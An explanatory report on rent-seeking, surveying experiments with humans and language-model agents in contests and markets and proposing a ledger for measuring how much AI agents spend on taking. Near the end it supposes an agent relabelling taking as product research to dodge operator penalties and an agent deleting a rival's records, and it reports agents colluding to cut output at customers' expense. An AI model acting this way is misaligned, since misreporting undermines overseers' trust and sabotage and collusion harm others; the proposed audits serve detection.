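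Arbitrage on blockchains also brings prices closer together, and Flashbots treats the successful trades as productive. But in its example, a direct trade would have needed about 0.15 percent of the gas that the bot used. Some searching is unavoidable, but much of it can happen outside the blockchain. Wu and Öz found that probing bots did 23 percent of the arbitrage on Base between June 2025 and February 2026 and produced 95 percent of the failed attempts. The other bots failed far less often, though nobody has counted the computation they used before sending their trades.

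## How do language-model and other AI agents behave in contests, and when they can steal?

*Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,395 people bid in a live all-pay auction, in 362 pairs of two people and 671 pairs of a person and an AI agent. In a typical pair, the winning bid averaged half the value of the prize. The agents were neural networks that had learned this one game from records of human play. Language models have played many other games, but few in which their effort reduces their payoff whether or not they win.

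### Bidding against a machine

Each pair in the experiment played 30 rounds for a prize of 100 points. The players raised a shared standing bid in steps of 5, and at the end of the round each paid their own last bid. Only the player who was behind could concede. A round also ended if that player did nothing for ten seconds. These rules give players the same reason to keep raising as Shubik's dollar auction does.

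The typical pair spent more than the median closing price of 50 points, because the loser paid too. If the loser had bid 45, the pair spent 95, nearly the whole prize. If the loser had stopped at 10 and the winner had kept raising alone, the pair spent 60. People often raised while they were already ahead, and these bids accounted for a little over half of what the typical participant added to the price. The typical pair's dissipation rate therefore lay between 50 and 95 percent. In 14.2 percent of pairs, the winning bid alone averaged more than the prize, and in 3.8 percent it averaged at least twice the prize.

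An AI opponent can change how people bid because it plays differently, or because people expect it to. To separate these effects, Ferraz and Houf varied both what participants read about their opponent and whom they faced, without telling anyone anything false. Some participants read only that they had "an opponent". Others read that it was a person, an AI trained to imitate people, or an AI trained to play optimally. Still others read that it was equally likely to be either of two types.

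Ferraz and Houf made these descriptions true by training two agents on about 104,000 actions taken by 206 pairs of people. One agent copied typical play, while the other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well. Neither agent learned during the auction. "Optimal" describes the aim of the training, and the resulting strategy was not proven to be the best.

In the baseline, two people were told nothing about each other, and the median price was 56.2.

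| Change | Effect on the median price |
|---|---|
| Told that the opponent is or may be a person | +6.7 |
| Told that it may be an optimising machine | −8.8 |
| Told that it is or may be "an AI" | −3.2 (could be chance) |
| Told that it is or may be an AI that imitates people | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Actually facing either AI agent | −9.3 |

A description of the opponent can therefore change how much people spend on a contest even when the prize, the rules and the opponent stay the same. In an analysis that Ferraz and Houf call exploratory, the descriptions changed how often people raised when ahead, but not how often they responded when behind. A raise by the leader increases the leader's own cost and helps only if it persuades the rival to give up, so the descriptions seem to have affected attempts at intimidation.

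Prices were lower against agents, but both players finished the 30 rounds with a profit in only 5.1 percent of the pairs with an agent, compared with 14.9 percent of the pairs of people. This is possible because whether both players profit also depends on how the wins are divided between them. Suppose every round ends with bids of 20 and 15. If the players take turns winning, each gains 975 points over 30 rounds. If one player wins 26 times, that player gains 2,020 points and the other loses 70. The pair spends the same amount in both cases, so the dissipation rate stays at 35 percent.

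Some pairs of people settled into taking turns at low prices, but pairs with an agent seldom did. Ferraz and Houf attribute this to the training data, since only 28 of the 206 pairs the agents learned from had reached a joint profit. They also cite earlier work in which machines built to cooperate did so. The finding about joint profit may therefore not hold for agents other than these two.

### Do cooperative models spend less on contests?

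In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 standard games. All 25 scored between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that models from different developers will be interchangeable in competitive settings but produce different results where cooperation matters.

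The index's narrow range is little evidence about appropriation, because only one of the study's four competitive games, the all-pay auction, lets players use up more or less of a prize. Affonso reports no separate results for that game and gives no formula for the index. In the first-price auction and the Vickrey auction (in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid), losers pay nothing and the winner's payment is a transfer. In the fourth game, Colonel Blotto, players spread fixed forces over several battlefields, so they can't commit more to the contest.

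The cooperation rate combines ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three in which players contribute to a common fund. The most and least cooperative models faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, some of which reward cooperation, and played each combination of game and strategy once. GPT-5 Nano also played against itself and 15 other language models. The difference in opponents explains only part of the gap, because the two models reacted differently to the same behaviour. After an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1 percent.

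In theory, cooperative models may hold back in contests because a contest can be a prisoner's dilemma, with zero effort as the cooperative choice. Suppose two agents compete for a prize of 100 in a lottery contest, and each can exert either 0 or 25 units of effort. If both exert 0, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. If both exert 25, each still has an even chance but expects only 25 after subtracting its effort. If only one exerts 25, it wins for certain and gains 75, while the other gets nothing.

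Affonso's bargaining results suggest that the connection between a model's cooperativeness and its effort in contests may be weak. In a game where two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands total more than 100, the models' demands clustered between 32 and 51 percent, regardless of how cooperative they were elsewhere. But a high demand in that game uses up no resources, so it is only indirect evidence about effort. Affonso has published the full data, including the bids in the all-pay auction, so a more direct test would be to compare each model's bids with its cooperation rate.

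Any such relationship could also change with the next release. In OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Similar scores on a competitiveness index do not mean that models compete well, either. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026, *Not Yet*) held Colonel Blotto tournaments in which each entry divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. More than 200 people entered. In both tournaments that included language models, people took all top ten places, even when models submitted as many entries as people. The best human entries concentrated on several states without abandoning the rest, while the models tended to submit simpler, more stereotyped allocations.

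The human entries closed in November 2025, so newer models may do better. The tournament also provides no evidence about waste, because every player had the same budget and no other use for it. People hardly changed their strategies when machines joined the pool of opponents, unlike the bidders in the live auction.

### Has anyone tested language models in a Tullock contest?

Nobody appears to have published a test of language models in a Tullock contest under that name. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, and none of them covered Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. This gap is odd, because economists have studied for more than three decades how people overspend in lottery contests.

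Teo predicts that in well-known games, language models will reproduce the textbook solution from their training data, while people will deviate from it because they cannot do the full calculation. By this prediction, two language models competing in a lottery contest for a prize of 100 should each bid about 25. Two people who overbid by the median 72 percent would each bid 43. In unfamiliar games, Teo expects models to make their own errors, which should depend more on the prompt's wording than human errors do.

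Evidence from ordinary auctions supports this prediction for only some models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with people in published experiments. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length, bid almost exactly at the equilibrium when each bidder knew its own value for the item. But GPT-4o deviated from equilibrium more than people did in five of seven settings, and the small model Llama-3-8B deviated several times more than people in every setting, although textbooks cover these auctions in detail. Affonso's results also fit Teo's account poorly. The textbook answer in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is to defect, yet Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds.

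Shah and colleagues found that models were better at reproducing which auctions people find difficult than at reproducing the size of people's errors. People deviate from the equilibrium by about 25 percent in first-price auctions and 6 percent in second-price auctions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did worse in first-price auctions. But people tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, while most models that deviated bid too little. None of the auctions in the study made losers pay, so the result may not carry over to contests. If it does, simulated contestants might help a designer guess which of two rules would cause more waste among people, but not how much waste to expect.

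One experiment did use the payoffs of a Tullock contest, although its subject was the sharing of network capacity. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for capacity worth 2, which the network divided in proportion to the bids. An agent that bids x₁ against x₂ therefore earns

2 · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

This is a lottery contest with V = 2 and r = 1, so the equilibrium bid is 0.5. When the prompt told the agents to maximise their earnings in the current round only, they converged on the equilibrium.

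A different prompt told the agents they would play ten rounds. It explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, each would still get the same capacity for less money. It also recommended bidding low, matching an opponent that did the same, and punishing one that took advantage. In one run with this prompt, the bids fell from 0.5 each to 0.1 and 0.2, and the agent that bid 0.1 reasoned that its rival would probably drop to 0.1 too.

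| Bids | Dissipation rate | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 15% | 0.57 and 1.13 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 10% | 0.90 and 0.90 |

This restraint lowers an agent's short-run earnings. Against a bid of 0.1, the most profitable reply is about 0.35, which earns 1.21 instead of 0.90. However, the prompt had spelled out the strategy, so the experiment shows that these agents can carry out a plan for mutual restraint, but not that they would think of one. When Yao and colleagues specified about ten rounds of play without the hint, the agents changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their starting bids. Restraint also broke down in larger groups when agents could see only the total of the bids, even though an agent needs only that total to calculate its best reply.

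The bids in this game are transfers to the network's operator, so the experiment would measure waste only if bidding used up a resource, such as processor time.

Language models have also played games related to the all-pay auction. The test games in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) include a war of attrition, in which the penalty for waiting grows until one player surrenders. In such a game, the time each player waits directly measures its effort.

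The website *Model Performance Leaderboard* lists average bids in an all-pay auction of 26.2 for Gemini Flash, 29.6 for Claude Haiku and 34.4 for GPT Mini. It does not give the value of the prize or the number of bidders, so readers cannot calculate the dissipation rate. If the prize was 100, bids averaging 30 would total 60 percent of its value with two bidders and 120 percent with four. The site also reports that average bids fell from 25 to 18 percent when the models could talk beforehand.

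### When agents can farm or rob

Several simulations let language models choose between producing goods and taking them, a choice that a contest for a fixed prize does not offer. In an early example, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), agents could farm, trade, rob or donate. Conflict was widespread at first, but the agents later submitted to a single ruler and then lived mostly in peace. If every robbery replaces a turn of farming, the share of turns spent on robbery is a rough measure of the appropriation share, though it leaves out whatever victims spend on resisting.

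*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) modifies the board game Diplomacy so that countries give up points when they arm. In the original game, countries use units (armies and fleets) to capture territories called supply centres. Each centre supports one unit, and players usually build as many units as they can. In the new version, a country earns a point each year for every centre that does not support a unit, and players try to collect as many points as possible. A country with six centres and two units earns four points that year and uses a third of its capacity for arms.

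Mukobi and colleagues found that the best language models of the time achieved high group welfare but were easy to exploit. In Hirshleifer's model, too, an unarmed agent cannot defend itself against an armed one. A low appropriation share can therefore indicate either lasting peace or agents that have failed to protect themselves.

Other simulations let agents attack at little or no loss to themselves. *Human Values Matter* (2026) simulates a community whose residents can give resources away or attack each other, and defines an attack as "coercive resource appropriation". The chance of success depends on how much richer the attacker is than the victim. If the formula is the usual logistic curve, the chance is 50 percent between equals and 88 percent for an attacker who is two units richer. A successful attacker takes all the victim's resources and removes the victim from the population, while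 a failed attack has no effect.

An attacker in this community risks nothing and uses up nothing, except perhaps the chance to do something else that turn. A community full of attacks could therefore have an appropriation share of zero, as with free theft. The simulation also favours the rich more than Hirshleifer's model does, because a resident's whole fortune counts towards an attack and none of it is spent.

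The same simulation has another action that looks more like a contest. Workers can raise resources for their factory to absorb another, and the factory that raises more is more likely to succeed. If the attempt uses up those resources, they count as effort, and comparing them with the factories' output would give an appropriation share.

The agents in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) decide what to produce and whether to attack. For comparison with language models, the game includes simple fixed-rule agents with separate settings for production and aggression, so a peaceful agent can easily be compared with an aggressive one that produces the same goods. But if an attack does not reduce production, agents do not face the choice between producing and taking that Hirshleifer's results depend on.

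*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) places agents in a world where they need energy to survive and can share it or attack each other. Agents could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them, which limited crowding but still forced them to interact. Behavior varied by model, and agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, shared less when they attacked more. To calculate an appropriation share from the number of attacks, one would also need to know how much energy agents spent on each attack and on defending themselves.

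*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) studies the outbreak of war rather than the resources it consumes. In each period of its basic game, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing. The game ends as soon as either attacks, or after ten periods, a limit the agents do not know about. The main results are whether and when war breaks out, and whether one side or both attacked. Agents do not choose how much to spend on weapons, so the game cannot distinguish complete disarmament from an armed peace in which both sides devote most of their resources to arms.

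### Markets and shared resources

In markets run by AI agents, we can observe useful competition as well as waste. Yao and colleagues found the same kind of restraint in a market game with several rounds as in their bidding game. The payoffs match those of two firms that produce at no cost and sell at a price of 15 minus their total output. The agents started at the equilibrium of 5 units each and within five rounds cut output to 3.75 each, which maximises their joint profit.

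Yao and colleagues call this cooperation. Each firm's profit rises from 25 to about 28, but the price rises from 5 to 7.5 and the customers' gain falls from 50 to about 28. Together, the firms and their customers are about 16 worse off. A benchmark that counts only the agents' earnings would score both this cartel and a truce between lobbyists as successes.

The agents also behaved differently near the end. In the ninth round one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the last round an agent chose 5.25, the best reply to a rival making 4.5. Affonso found a similar change in Google's models in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. At least for these models, restraint seems to depend on whether a rival could retaliate in a later round.

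Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found that buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Sellers would then have a reason to spend money on speed, as high-frequency traders do, even if customers gained nothing from it. The result measures buyers' poor choices, however, not sellers' spending on speed.

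Which model the buyer uses can matter just as much to sellers. Affonso cites a study of shopping agents in which one fitness tracker accounted for 45 percent of purchases when the buyers were Claude Sonnet 4, but only 6 percent when they were GPT-5.1. A seller could respond by improving the product, or merely by rewriting its description to suit a particular model.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports how often orders from buyer and seller agents led to a transaction, and how this varied with the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would accept. In a market that works well, the buyers willing to pay the most and the sellers willing to accept the least should trade most often. If they do not, some gains from trade are avoidably lost. But an order that nobody accepts is not appropriation, because the agent that placed it was offering to trade.

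*Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which users share resources. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. This is also evidence of avoidable loss, though appropriation may not be the cause.

In one of Affonso's games, a shared resource can collapse even though nobody uses any resources to fight over it. Each player takes up to 50 units from a pool of 100, and if the players take more than 70 in total, everyone gets nothing. If two players take 40 each, they lose the whole pool, but the appropriation share is zero because taking units uses no resources. The share would rise if the players' agents used computation to race each other to the pool, as arbitrage bots do on blockchains.

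## How can the share spent on taking be measured?

Few simulations of AI agents record what the agents spend on taking and guarding, which is needed to calculate an appropriation share. Economists studying people have the same problem, so some have inferred the spending from the value of the prizes people compete for, and others have added up budgets for lobbyists, locks and armies. Their estimates for whole countries range from a few percent of output to almost half.

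### Working backwards from the prize

Posner assumed that firms together spend as much to obtain a monopoly as it is worth. This requires that anyone can compete for the monopoly, so that firms keep spending until their expected profit is zero. It also requires that the resources they use are available at a constant price. If lobbyists were scarce and raised their fees, part of the spending would be a transfer to them.

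Under these conditions, ten firms with equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million would each spend $100,000. The winner would look very profitable, while the nine losers would spend a total of $900,000 on campaigns that few people hear about. Posner thought this explained why such costs had "largely eluded observation".

The assumption greatly changes estimates of the harm from monopoly. The economist Arnold Harberger had calculated that monopoly raised American manufacturers' prices by about 6 percent, and that the deadweight loss was at most 0.1 percent of gross national product (GNP). If a 6 percent price rise reduces sales by about 6 percent, the deadweight loss is only about 3 percent of the extra money the remaining customers pay. That extra money would therefore be about 3.3 percent of GNP. If firms spent it all on becoming monopolists, the total loss would be 3.4 percent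 of GNP instead of 0.1 percent.

Posner made this calculation but rejected the result, because Harberger had estimated the price rise from firms' profits. If firms spend their monopoly profits on obtaining monopolies, their accounts show only normal profits. For example, studies suggested that regulation had raised American air fares by an average of 66 percent, yet the airlines earned no more than a normal return. They had spent the extra revenue on better service to compete for passengers. Posner therefore recommended estimating price increases from studies of particular industries.

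Krueger's estimates, 7.3 percent of national income for India and 15 percent of GNP for Turkey, also depend heavily on a few assumptions. Import licences made up 70 percent of the Indian total. An official committee had reported that licences were worth between 100 and 500 percent of their face value, and Krueger cautiously assumed 75 percent of the value of imports. At 100 percent, the total would rise to 9 percent of national income, and at 500 percent, to 36 percent.

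Krueger had prices for a sample of about a tenth of Turkey's imports. These goods cost importers 1,443 million lira, including duties, and sold at wholesale for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed a markup of 50 percent for normal wholesaling costs and attributed the remaining 1,404 million to the licences. A markup of 100 percent would halve the estimate for the country, from 15 percent to about 7.5.

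Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) describes the value of the licences as an upper bound on what people spent competing for them. That is reasonable if competitors avoid expected losses, but people in laboratory contests sometimes spend more than the prize is worth. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) also treated the value of rents as equal to the cost of seeking them. It included controls on capital, goods and labour markets as well as foreign trade, and put the total at 30 to 45 percent of India's GNP for 1980–81.

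Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *Rent Seeking: The Social Cost of Contestable Benefits* that contest theory can indicate when this method is reasonable. For example, it is reasonable when entry is free, but not when the rivals are groups whose members leave the work to each other.

Hillman and Long also explain why researchers rarely observe the contests themselves. Nobody routinely records the resources that rivals use, and winners usually attribute their gains to hard work and competence. Politicians who answer to voters have a reason to disguise favours. In an example from Tullock, bus drivers receive their rents by driving nearly empty buses on routes that make no economic sense. Paying the drivers to do nothing would waste less, but voters would notice.

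A newer method estimates rent-seeking from the kinds of businesses that gather around governments. Melo and Neilson (2023), in *Introducing an index of rent seeking*, compare metropolitan areas that contain an American state capital with a weighted average of areas that do not. If a capital has 30 lobbying firms per 100,000 people and the weighted average is 20, the extra 10 are a sign of rent-seeking. The index covers 2004 to 2020 and allows comparisons between states and years. But it counts businesses instead of their spending, and it would miss rent-seeking that is equally common everywhere.

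### Adding up the spending

*The social cost of rent-seeking* (Laband and Sophocleus, 1988) gave an early estimate of that cost. The journal's editor added an unusual note, in which he wrote that the approach had obvious weaknesses but that he could think of no way of doing better.

In a more detailed study, *An Estimate of Resource Expenditures on Transfer Activity in the United States*, Laband and Sophocleus (1992) estimated what Americans spent in 1985, privately and through the state, to bring about or prevent transfers other than charity and voluntary exchange. The total was nearly $1 trillion, or about a quarter of GNP. Because it includes the cost of preventing transfers, this figure is close in concept to an appropriation share that includes defence.

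Such totals depend on which activities researchers include. The Institute for Economics and Peace's *Violence Containment in the US Report* (2015) puts federal spending on containing violence at about 9 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). That figure includes veterans' affairs and interest on military debt, which partly reflect past wars. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate that persuasion, broadly defined, accounted for as much as 30 percent of American GDP in 2012, but not all persuasion is part of a conflict, and some gives people useful information.

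Researchers also disagree about how to classify individual items. North and Wallis (1982), who studied government budgets in 16 developed countries, conceded that their division between transfers and other spending was partly arbitrary. A book review from the Independent Institute notes that defence spending protects people's lives and freedom as well as their wealth, so only part of it fits a definition based on wealth.

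Classification matters less when a country is fighting a major war. Smith (2025) reports in *Issues in Measuring Defence Output* that Britain devoted half its output to defence in the Second World War, and that Ukraine was said to be devoting about 40 percent in 2024.

### Why GDP counts locks as output

GDP does not separate making from taking. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The GDP Accounts Ignore "Bads"* (2015) describes a hypothetical wave of burglaries that leads people to buy alarms, better locks and fiercer dogs. GDP rises if they pay for these out of savings.

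GDP includes the victims' locks but not the burglars' work. Havinga, Singh and colleagues (2006) explain the rule in *Illegal Activities in the 1993 SNA*, a paper for the United Nations Statistics Division. An illegal drug sale counts as production because both sides agree to it, while robbery and extortion don't count because the victim doesn't agree. By the same reasoning, a lobbyist's services count as output because the client buys them voluntarily, even if a rival's lobbyist cancels out their effect.

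Skaperdas and Vaidya object that two sides could often get the same result if neither spent anything, so counting their spending as output assumes that it creates value in some other way. In a related dispute with the designers of the American national accounts, the economist Simon Kuznets wanted a peacetime measure that left out military spending. Conversable Economist's *Why Did Simon Kuznets Want to Leave Military Spending Out of GDP* (2019) prefers Kuznets's 1941 view that if GDP includes private guards and city police, it should include the military too.

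Smith says that most national accounts set the output of armed forces equal to its cost. A British review published in 2025 suggested multiplying defence spending by readiness and dividing by an index of geopolitical risk. If spending rose by half, readiness stayed the same and the risk index doubled, output would rise by half under the cost-based method but fall by a quarter under the new one. The new method can therefore reflect an arms race that costs more and leaves a country less secure. Smith warns that the risk index is erratic, and that the best outcome of prevention is that nothing happens, which is hard to measure.

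### A ledger for AI agents

An operator can often see far more of an AI agent's spending than a statistician can see of a lobbyist's. The method proposed below uses records of the agent's spending to estimate an appropriation share. Nobody appears to have tested it on real agents' logs.

The operator first chooses a common unit. Money lets the operator add up unlike resources, such as processor time and purchased data, but prices can include transfers. Probing bots on the Optimism network, for example, used more than half of the computation but paid less than a tenth of the fees. Computation is closer to what the agents use up, though it leaves out anything they buy. Time is easy to record but can mislead, because an agent that waits an hour for a reply may use almost nothing. Whatever the unit, the total should include work that the agent delegates to other agents.

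The operator then sorts the logged actions into production, taking, defence and unclear cases. Taking and defence both count as appropriation. To separate them from production, the operator can ask whether an action would have been worthwhile if nobody else had wanted the same prize. Finding a cheaper supplier would still be worthwhile, but working out how to appear above a rival in search results would not. Defence is worthwhile only if someone else might take or interfere with what the agent has. The national accountants' test of mutual agreement would not work here, because cloud companies willingly sell the computation that rivals use against each other.

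Suppose that two agents sell competing products on an online marketplace, and each uses 100 units of resources as follows:

| Activity | Units | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the product | 60 | Production |
| Outranking the rival | 25 | Taking |
| Guarding against manipulation | 10 | Defence |
| Negotiating | 5 | Unclear |

The share spent on taking is 25 percent if defence is excluded and 35 percent if it is included. Negotiation is hard to classify because it can find a delivery date that suits both sides or only determine who gets the better price. If all negotiation were counted as appropriation, the share including defence would be 40 percent, so the operator can report a range of 35 to 40 percent.

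Two people should sort the same log independently, since how much they disagree gives some idea of the error. Errors inflate the measured share most for agents that do little appropriation. If the sorters put 10 percent of appropriation under production and 10 percent of production under appropriation, a true share of 35 percent is measured as 38 percent, but a true share of 5 percent is measured as 14 percent, almost three times the true figure.

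### Separating the agent from its situation

Profit-seeking alone can explain the 25 units that each seller spends on outranking the other, even if the spending looks aggressive. If the sale is worth 100 to each agent and the ranking works like a lottery contest, 25 is the equilibrium effort for two agents that care only about their own profit.

The raw share therefore reflects the situation at least as much as the agent. The table shows how the equilibrium changes for a prize of 100. The last column gives the ratio of spending to equilibrium effort for an agent that always spends 35.

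| Situation | Equilibrium effort | Share of the agent's resources | Ratio if the agent spends 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 contestants, r = 1, 100 units each | 25 | 25% | 1.4 |
| 10 contestants, r = 1, 100 units each | 9 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2 contestants, r = 0.5, 100 units each | 12.5 | 12.5% | 2.8 |
| 2 contestants, r = 1, 200 units each | 25 | 12.5% | 1.4 |

The raw share also depends on wealth when agents fight over what they produce, because the poorer of two otherwise identical agents devotes a larger share to fighting.

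Some rules keep the share spent on taking low by making effort useless. Posner noted that labour unions had restricted membership to white people or to the sons of members, conditions that other job seekers could not meet whatever they did. Such rules reduce spending on getting in, but the low spending is hardly evidence of good relations between members and the people they exclude.

To learn about the agent, the operator can divide its observed effort by the equilibrium effort:

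adjusted ratio = observed effort / equilibrium effort

An agent that spends 35 where the equilibrium is 25 has a ratio of 35/25, or 1.4. The median excess of 72 percent in Sheremeta's review of lottery-contest experiments corresponds to a ratio of 1.72. This calculation leaves out the 10 units of defence in the example because Tullock's formula covers only effort to win the prize.

A test needs more than one setting to show why an agent overspends. The agent in the table that always spends 35 has ratios from 1.4 to 3.9 because it ignores the number of rivals and the rules. Another agent might spend 35 in the first setting, 12.6 in the second and 17.5 in the third. Its ratio is 1.4 each time, which suggests that it understands the incentives but consistently overspends. In a test that used only the first setting, both agents would have the same ratio.

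A geometric mean is better than an ordinary one for averaging the ratio of an agent's effort to the equilibrium effort across settings. If an agent spends twice the equilibrium in one setting and half in another, the ordinary mean is 1.25, while the geometric mean is 1. In an all-pay auction, where agents should randomise, the operator has to compare average bids over many rounds with the equilibrium average. If the equilibrium effort is zero, as it can be when a little fighting achieves almost nothing, the ratio is undefined. The operator could then report the agent's effort as a fraction of its resources.

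An agent's spending can also be compared with the best reply to what its rival actually spends. If the rival spends 64 on a prize of 100 when r is 1, the most profitable reply is only 16, so an agent that spends the equilibrium amount of 25 exceeds its best reply by more than half. Reporting the comparisons with both the equilibrium and the best reply would help distinguish an agent that expects its rival to behave sensibly from one that ignores what the rival does.

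Agents may also value the prize differently. Hillman and Long give a formula for a lottery contest with m active contestants:

total effort E = (m − 1) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂ + … + 1/V_m)

effort of contestant i = E − E²/V_i

With valuations of 100, 80 and 60, the equilibrium efforts are about 25, 18 and 8. An agent that spends 20 is below its equilibrium effort if it values the prize at 100, but at more than two and a half times that effort if it values the prize at 60. An operator who doesn't know what a sale is worth to the agent's owner could easily confuse a high valuation with a taste for winning.

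Errors in estimating r cause similar problems. If r is really 1.4, the equilibrium effort for two equal rivals is 35, and the agent's ratio is 1 instead of 1.4. An operator can estimate r from how often the agent that exerts more effort wins. In a two-person contest, an agent that exerts twice its rival's effort wins two thirds of the time if r is 1 and four fifths of the time if r is 2.

Estimating r takes a lot of data. If the agent with double the effort wins 67 of 100 contests, values of r from about 0.7 to 1.3 are within one standard error. Across that range, the corresponding ratio for an agent that spends 35 falls from about 2.0 to 1.1. Test contests with known rules and prizes are therefore better for evaluating agents than logs from a real market.

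### What can distort the numbers

Some actions serve both production and taking. Suppose 10 of the 60 units spent on the product went into rewriting its description, which informs buyers and also raises the offer's rank. The appropriation share, including defence, is 35 percent if all 10 units count as production and 45 percent if they count as taking.

Because the agents are software, the operator can run the same agent again without a rival. If it then spends only 6 units on the description, the other 4 were a response to competition, and counting them as taking gives a share of 39 percent. But this share can overstate appropriation, because competition also leads agents to do more useful work. Posner's airlines improved their service to win passengers from each other, and the passengers benefited, although by less than the improvements cost.

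**An act that uses few resources can do great damage.** An agent might spend a tenth of a unit on a command that deletes its rival's customer records. Its own appropriation share would rise only from 35 to 35.1 percent. That increase would barely reflect the damage, just as the saboteur's small expense barely reflected the damage to the machinery.

The pair's share could even fall. Suppose the rival uses an extra 50 units to restore the records, and the operator logs this as production. The two agents then use 250 units, of which about 70 are appropriation, so their share drops from 35 to 28 percent because of the attack. GDP has the same problem when it counts cleaning up after a disaster as output. The ledger therefore needs a separate entry for damage, which should include repairs.

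If each message to a marketplace costs 0.01 units, an agent that spends 25 units can send 2,500 messages. If the cost falls to 0.001 units, equilibrium spending in a lottery contest is still 25 units, but the agent can now send 25,000 messages. The number of messages rises tenfold, while the share of the agent's resources spent on them stays the same.

The marketplace also pays to process messages. At 0.002 units per message, an increase from 2,500 to 25,000 messages per agent raises its cost from 5 units per agent to 50. A ledger that covers only the agents would omit this cost, which is now twice what each agent spends. If an agent pays a flat subscription and each further message is free, its spending on messages no longer depends on how hard it competes, and Tullock's formula gives no finite effort to compare with that spending. The operator would then have to log the computation and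 value it at the cost of supplying it rather than the price the agent pays.

**Benefits to third parties** reduce the waste but leave the appropriation share unchanged. Suppose the two sellers spend 50 units between them trying to outrank each other, and buyers get product photographs worth 12 units to them as a by-product. If a photographer could have supplied the same photographs for 5 units, the contest saved buyers at most 5 units, and the waste is 45. The waste would be 38 only if getting the photographs another way would have cost at least 12 units.

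Skaperdas and Vaidya reason similarly about military research. Several technologies in the iPhone came from military laboratories, but they argue that governments would have produced at least as much civilian technology by spending the same money directly on civilian research. The cost of the direct route is often hard to estimate, so an operator should report the benefit to outsiders separately and not subtract a guess from the appropriation share.

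If operators penalise agents for a high share, agents may learn to label taking as making. Suppose one of the sellers spends 25 units on outranking its rival but logs 15 of them as product research. Its recorded share, including defence, falls from 35 to 20 percent, although its behaviour has not changed. The adjusted ratio would fall too. An agent that spends 35 units where the equilibrium is 25, but hides 15 of them, would have a recorded ratio of 0.8 and look unusually restrained.

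An accounting rule can have the same effect without any attempt to deceive. Workers on some collective farms regularly took part of the harvest to supplement their low pay, and Havinga and colleagues proposed recording such recurrent theft as wages. This makes sense for measuring household income, but it would remove the theft from a record of appropriation.

An operator can check for mislabelling by auditing a random sample of the production entries. In the example, the agent labels 75 units as production, but 15 of them are taking. If the auditor examines 100 randomly chosen entries of equal size and identifies them correctly, the estimate of mislabelled taking will usually be within about 3 units of the true figure. The auditor should look at what each action changed for buyers and rivals instead of relying on the agent's description. For example, an entry for product research would deserve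 a closer look if it led to no change in the product but was followed by a rise in rank.
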